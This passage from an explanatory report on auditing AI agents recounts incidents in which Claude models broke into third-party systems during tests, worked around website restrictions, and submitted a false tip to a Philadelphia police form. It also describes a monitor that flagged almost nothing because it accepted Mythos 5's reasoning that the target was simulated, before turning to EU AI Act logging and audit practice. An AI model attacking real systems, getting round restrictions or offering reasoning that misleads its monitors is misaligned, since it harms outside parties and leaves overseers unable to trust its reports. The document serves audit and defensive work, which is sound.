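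The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, but a deployer cannot count on an outside party to notice a single agent.

### The incident the first search missed

Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, but this count was complete only for the runs it searched. The company had used AI agents to find the tests in which Claude could have had internet access, and the agents missed a set of transcripts. One of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems.

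Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for an outside audit by METR, before METR had examined anything. An auditor can look for similar omissions by asking for a list of all runs, taken from billing or computing records, and comparing it with the list of runs the company searched.

The wider search of 481 million transcripts also covered training runs, sub-agents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one knew what the four looked like.

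In a narrower search of recent internal tests, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none of these incidents had compromised an outside system. Finding such near misses lets a company fix a setting before an agent does damage with it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

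In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading, concluding that Claude's statements had been too weak a basis for firm claims about what Claude believed.

Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the models' actions and written reasoning, but it now tested its interpretation with experiments. It restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence it gave them, and observed what they did next. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, stronger signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Those signs made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It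 stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore understand the evidence, but during the task it interpreted the same evidence in a way that allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

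This evidence does not show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of the attack, and the model may have been persuaded by its own arguments. For an audit, though, its statements about the simulation were self-reports, and the experiments contradicted the conclusion Anthropic had drawn from those statements.

The experiments also showed that an earlier encouraging result was unusual. In July, Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that its most recent model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that the target was real. When the company reran the model from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

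Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that an easy precaution is to state in the instructions which systems an agent may touch. None of the original prompts did this.

An ordinary deployer can run a simpler version of these experiments, as in the earlier example of the supplier's delivery delay. If the purchasing agent pays an invoice that has no matching order and writes that it did so because it took the invoice for a test document, the firm can repeat the task with a clearly genuine invoice. If the agent still pays in most runs, marking test documents more clearly will not fix the problem.

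### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have flagged the first three incidents. Two of them produced very different results:

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact monitor that reads reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | About 1% flagged | Incident flagged, mainly because the model wrote about the harm |
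| Auto mode, which does not read reasoning | 55% of actions blocked | 66% blocked | 7% blocked |

The after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the case that Anthropic considers most serious. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic showed it only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

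A model's reasoning can hide a violation from a monitor, but removing it from every transcript could make the monitor miss other violations. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results, because they did not make the harm obvious.

The safest approach is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review a transcript if either run flags it. This roughly doubles the cost of monitoring and will raise more false alarms. A firm with limited resources could do the second run only for high-risk calls, which would mean 400 extra checks a day for the purchasing agent.

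Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The company built the monitors after learning what had happened, as OpenAI did with its tests.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, on better terms than it had at OpenAI. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation against the evidence.

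### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed a less obvious kind of violation than the break-ins, which were recognisable as serious once someone read the transcripts. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

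On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic found the tip about two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

Claude sent the tip through a public form, so it did not have to break into anything. A search for break-ins can easily miss such an action, since the transcript shows an ordinary web form and a successful submission. The police had their own record of the tip but could not tell from it that an AI model had written the message. Once they had marked the tip as spam, they had no reason to look for the sender.

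The purchasing agent could similarly send a false complaint through a supplier's contact form. The supplier might ignore it, and the firm's bank record would not show it. The firm should therefore list every form and message that its agent sends to outsiders, and check a sample to see whether the contents are true as well as whether the agent was allowed to send them.

### Delays and records compared

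| Case | Delay before discovery | What led to the discovery | State of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | An alert about later activity, then a match with Hugging Face's records | A little over 90% of activity on the board, with some false entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Complete enough to rerun the models from chosen points |
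| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR | Kept, but outside the first search |
| False police tip | About 2 months | Anthropic's own checks | Anthropic could identify the model and the date, and the police had received the tip |

The delays are not a fair way to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents attacked in large numbers and set off alarms at two companies, while Anthropic's incidents each involved one agent at a time. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. A team first saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the company recognised how serious the problem was.

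In all four cases, most of the evidence existed long before anyone understood it. Better logging would have helped a little, for example by giving OpenAI's investigators the time of each action. But the companies would have gained more by reading the transcripts they already had, starting with a random sample from every kind of test, including tests they assumed were isolated from the outside world.

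The delays also affect how long to keep records. Only the attack on Hugging Face was discovered within 30 days, the period for which the purchasing firm might keep the full content of every tool call. After that, the firm would have only the content of its high-risk calls and a random sample of the rest, which is little help if an agent causes harm through a call that nobody thought was risky. The full content takes up about 1.5 terabytes a year, so the firm can afford to keep all of it for a year, provided that privacy law allows it and the firm restricts who can read it.

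## Laws and standards on logging, oversight and audit

Privacy law may limit how long a firm can keep its agents' records, while other laws set a minimum. Tax and accounting rules, for example, require a firm to keep its invoices whether a person or an agent paid them. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, sets duties on logging, log retention and human oversight. These duties cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and none applies before December 2027.

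### Which agents count as high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are products that need an outside assessment before sale, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because of their intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of uses is exhaustive.

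Broad access to tools therefore does not make an agent high-risk. The purchasing agent can spend the firm's money, but these rules do not cover it because buying packaging is not on the list. They normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, since recruitment is on the list.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be the developer of the underlying model, a software company that built an agent around that model, or a deployer that built the agent for its own use.

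Adding a human approver does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Splitting the work among several agents does not change the classification either. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third emails the rejections, the Commission would assess all three as a single system.

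Many companies sell agents for general office work. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the intended purpose of such an agent includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a high-risk use such as recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes the agent for it.

A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by accident. Suppose a supplier sells the purchasing agent only for procurement, and the firm starts using it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The firm has changed the agent's intended purpose and may legally become its provider. It would then be responsible for the agent's logging capabilities as well as keeping the logs.

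The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The dates that now apply

The Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and took effect six days before that date. Much of the commentary on the Act still gives the original date.

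One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for what an adequate log contains.

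High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents may not keep this exemption for long, since suppliers often replace the underlying model. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change is likely to be disputed.

Every deployer, including the purchasing firm, must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with its AI systems. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

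### What Articles 12, 14 and 26 require

Article 12 concerns how a system is built, so it applies mainly to the provider. The European Commission's online text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it.

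The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Every other high-risk system must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article does not mention tool calls, their arguments or the protection of logs against alteration.

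The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

A stop button helps only if someone has time to press it, and nobody at PocketOS had time. The article allows controls built into the system, which could include a delay before deletions take effect. But it sets no limit on how often the people overseeing the system may miss a problem. Testers in Anthropic's study were shown a prompt and could refuse, but they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

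Article 26 contains the deployer's own duties. In the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, which reproduces the article as adopted in 2024, a deployer of a high-risk system must, among other things:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use
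- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them and unless other law provides otherwise
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The duty to suspend use is probably the most valuable of these for oversight, because it attaches a consequence to a finding.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, points out that Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for automation bias unevenly. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent overseers but does not mention the bias, even though the deployer decides how many requests each person must review in a day.

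### Guidance written for agents

The AI Act places few requirements on the purchasing agent's logs, so the firm has to look to voluntary guidance, some of which suits agents better. IMDA's voluntary framework for agentic AI asks organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Its most useful advice for an auditor is to extend identity management to agents, so that a firm can track each one and establish who is accountable for it.

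Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026, which produced ten principles for managing agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards. The report divides the duties as follows:

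| Party | Duty |
|---|---|
| Agent developer, the company that builds the agent, often around another company's model | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. Give users a way to inspect what the agent did |
| Deployer | Configure the logging for its own circumstances, protect the logs, make any tampering evident, and set up monitoring and alerts |
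| Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents | Keep the audit trail coherent when work passes between agents or organisations |

If the purchasing firm runs its own orchestration software, it has the last two duties. If it rents the software, the operator must keep the audit trail coherent, and the firm needs a contract that gives it access to the combined record.

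This principle is much closer than Article 12 to what an auditor needs, because it specifically covers the parameters of each tool call. The report also describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That is a generous reading of the AI Act, whose logging article requires automatic records but does not mention tampering.

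Under a separate principle on identity, model developers should give notice of material changes to a model, such as further training, so that deployers can recheck the agent's credentials. Auditors could use the same notice. The principles have no legal force, and according to the report, practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for single agents.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST has also asked companies how to secure agents, and its cybersecurity centre has published a paper on how existing methods of identification and authorisation could apply to them. This early work does not yet give auditors a standard to test a firm against. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private firms, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.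 The purchasing firm could do the same with the Singapore principles when it buys an agent.

### What established audit practice adds

Financial auditors have long had to judge records kept by the people they are auditing. Three of their ideas transfer well to agents.

**Separation of duties.** A well-run firm divides the work of making a payment among several people, so that none of them can steal money and hide the theft alone. One adds suppliers to the system, another approves invoices, a third releases the money and a fourth compares the accounts with the bank statement. An agent with credentials for all four jobs removes this protection, and the firm may not notice, because each credential seemed reasonable when someone granted it.

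Splitting the jobs among four copies of the same model restores only part of the protection, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. It is safer to leave at least one job to a person or to software with fixed rules. Changes to suppliers' bank details are a good candidate, because they are rare and a single false one can misdirect every later payment to that supplier. The engineers who run the agent's platform should also be unable to edit its logs.

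**Sufficient and appropriate evidence.** In auditing standards, "sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence, and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. Gathering more evidence does not make up for its poor quality. A thousand of the agent's own summaries are weak support for the claim that it paid only approved suppliers, because the same faulty process wrote them all. Sixty entries from the bank's record, matched to the list of suppliers approved at the time, are much better support, though they are irrelevant to whether the agent chose the cheapest supplier.

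An auditor can test that a control exists on a particular day, or that it worked throughout a period. Accountants write both kinds of report on software suppliers, called SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over several months.

Suppose the firm requires a manager to approve every payment above €5,000. To test that the control exists, the auditor could look at the setting on 4 March and follow one payment through the system. But the auditor would miss it if an engineer switched the control off for a week in April. To test the whole period, the auditor could draw 60 payments above €5,000 at random from six months of bank records and check that each was approved beforehand. If these payments are spread evenly over 26 weeks, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one from the week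 when the control was off (1 − (25/26)⁶⁰). If the firm kept a log of changes to the setting, checking that would be quicker.

The auditor has to draw the sample of payments from the bank's record. A sample from the approval log would contain only approved payments, so the test could not detect any made without approval.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms preparing for the AI Act often assume an organisational chart is enough to demonstrate human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even complete documentation proves little if the reviewer has never stopped anything. An auditor can plant violations to test whether the reviewer stops them.

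### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between audits that reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. The levels are designed for outside audits of frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at most about a year behind the best.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
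|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
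| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A deployer cannot simply adopt these levels. An audit of a developer may examine the model's internals, its training and the developer's use of computing power, and a deployer that bought the model cannot give an auditor access to any of these. A developer's good result is also little evidence that the deployer uses the model safely, because the deployer's agent may still have a shared password and no spending limit.

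The question of how much the auditor has taken on trust still applies. An auditor of the purchasing firm should state whether the conclusions rest on managers' answers, on logs the firm selected, or on records obtained directly from the bank. A deployer is easier to audit than a developer in this respect, because the bank has no reason to hide the firm's payments, whereas much of the evidence about a developer's internal use of AI exists only inside that company.

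Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An audit of the purchasing agent could name the model version, tools and permissions it covered, and lapse when any of them changed materially. The firm would not have to repeat everything after each change. A new model would require new tests of the agent's behaviour, but the comparison with bank records could continue.

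Their proposal covers whole organisations, including how they make safety decisions, because tests of a model in isolation can miss risks that arise elsewhere. Such an audit would have covered OpenAI's response to its early warnings. A deployer's auditor should likewise ask who received each alert and what they did about it. The audited organisation should be able to correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions.

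### Keeping the logs and still lacking answers

Suppose that in 2028 the firm buys a recruitment agent that reads applications for warehouse jobs, scores them and emails the rejections. The agent is high-risk, so the firm must keep its automatically generated logs. A typical entry is "14 March, 09:14 to 09:16, recruitment service, application 5512, score 41, rejection sent". The firm deletes each entry after six months.

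The firm has probably met its duty to keep logs, because that duty covers only what the system generates. A regulator might decide that such brief entries do not provide the traceability that Article 12 requires, but that complaint would be mainly against the provider. In May, the rejected applicant, whom the firm has told about the agent as Article 26 requires, asks for an explanation. An auditor tries to answer the five questions:

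| Question | What the log contains | What the auditor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | "Recruitment service" | A way to tell apart the two agents that share this account |
| On whose authority? | Nothing | The scoring instructions in force on 14 March, which a manager has since replaced |
| What did the agent do? | A score and "rejection sent" | The text of the email, and the parts of the application that the agent read |
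| What effect did it have? | "Rejection sent" | The mail server's delivery record, which the firm deleted after 30 days |
| Did the agent report it truthfully? | Nothing | A record of the files it opened, to compare with its claim to have read every application in full |

The duty to keep the agent's logs arguably does not cover the mail server's records, because the server is not part of the AI system. If the supplier hosts the agent, the transcripts that could fill the other gaps may be on the supplier's computers. The duty covers only logs under the firm's control, so the firm would not breach it if the supplier deleted the transcripts.

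If the applicant had complained in October, even the brief entry would have been gone. A six-month retention period would also have been too short for Anthropic's fourth incident, which the company discovered after about seven months.

According to the IAPP, most mid-sized companies have record retention policies, but they often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

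The firm can close most of these gaps before it buys the agent. The contract could require the supplier to give each agent a separate identity, record the full arguments of every tool call and the version of the instructions in force, and provide access to transcripts for a year, if privacy law allows it. During the trial period, the firm could pick ten rejections from its mail server's record and ask the supplier to reconstruct each one.
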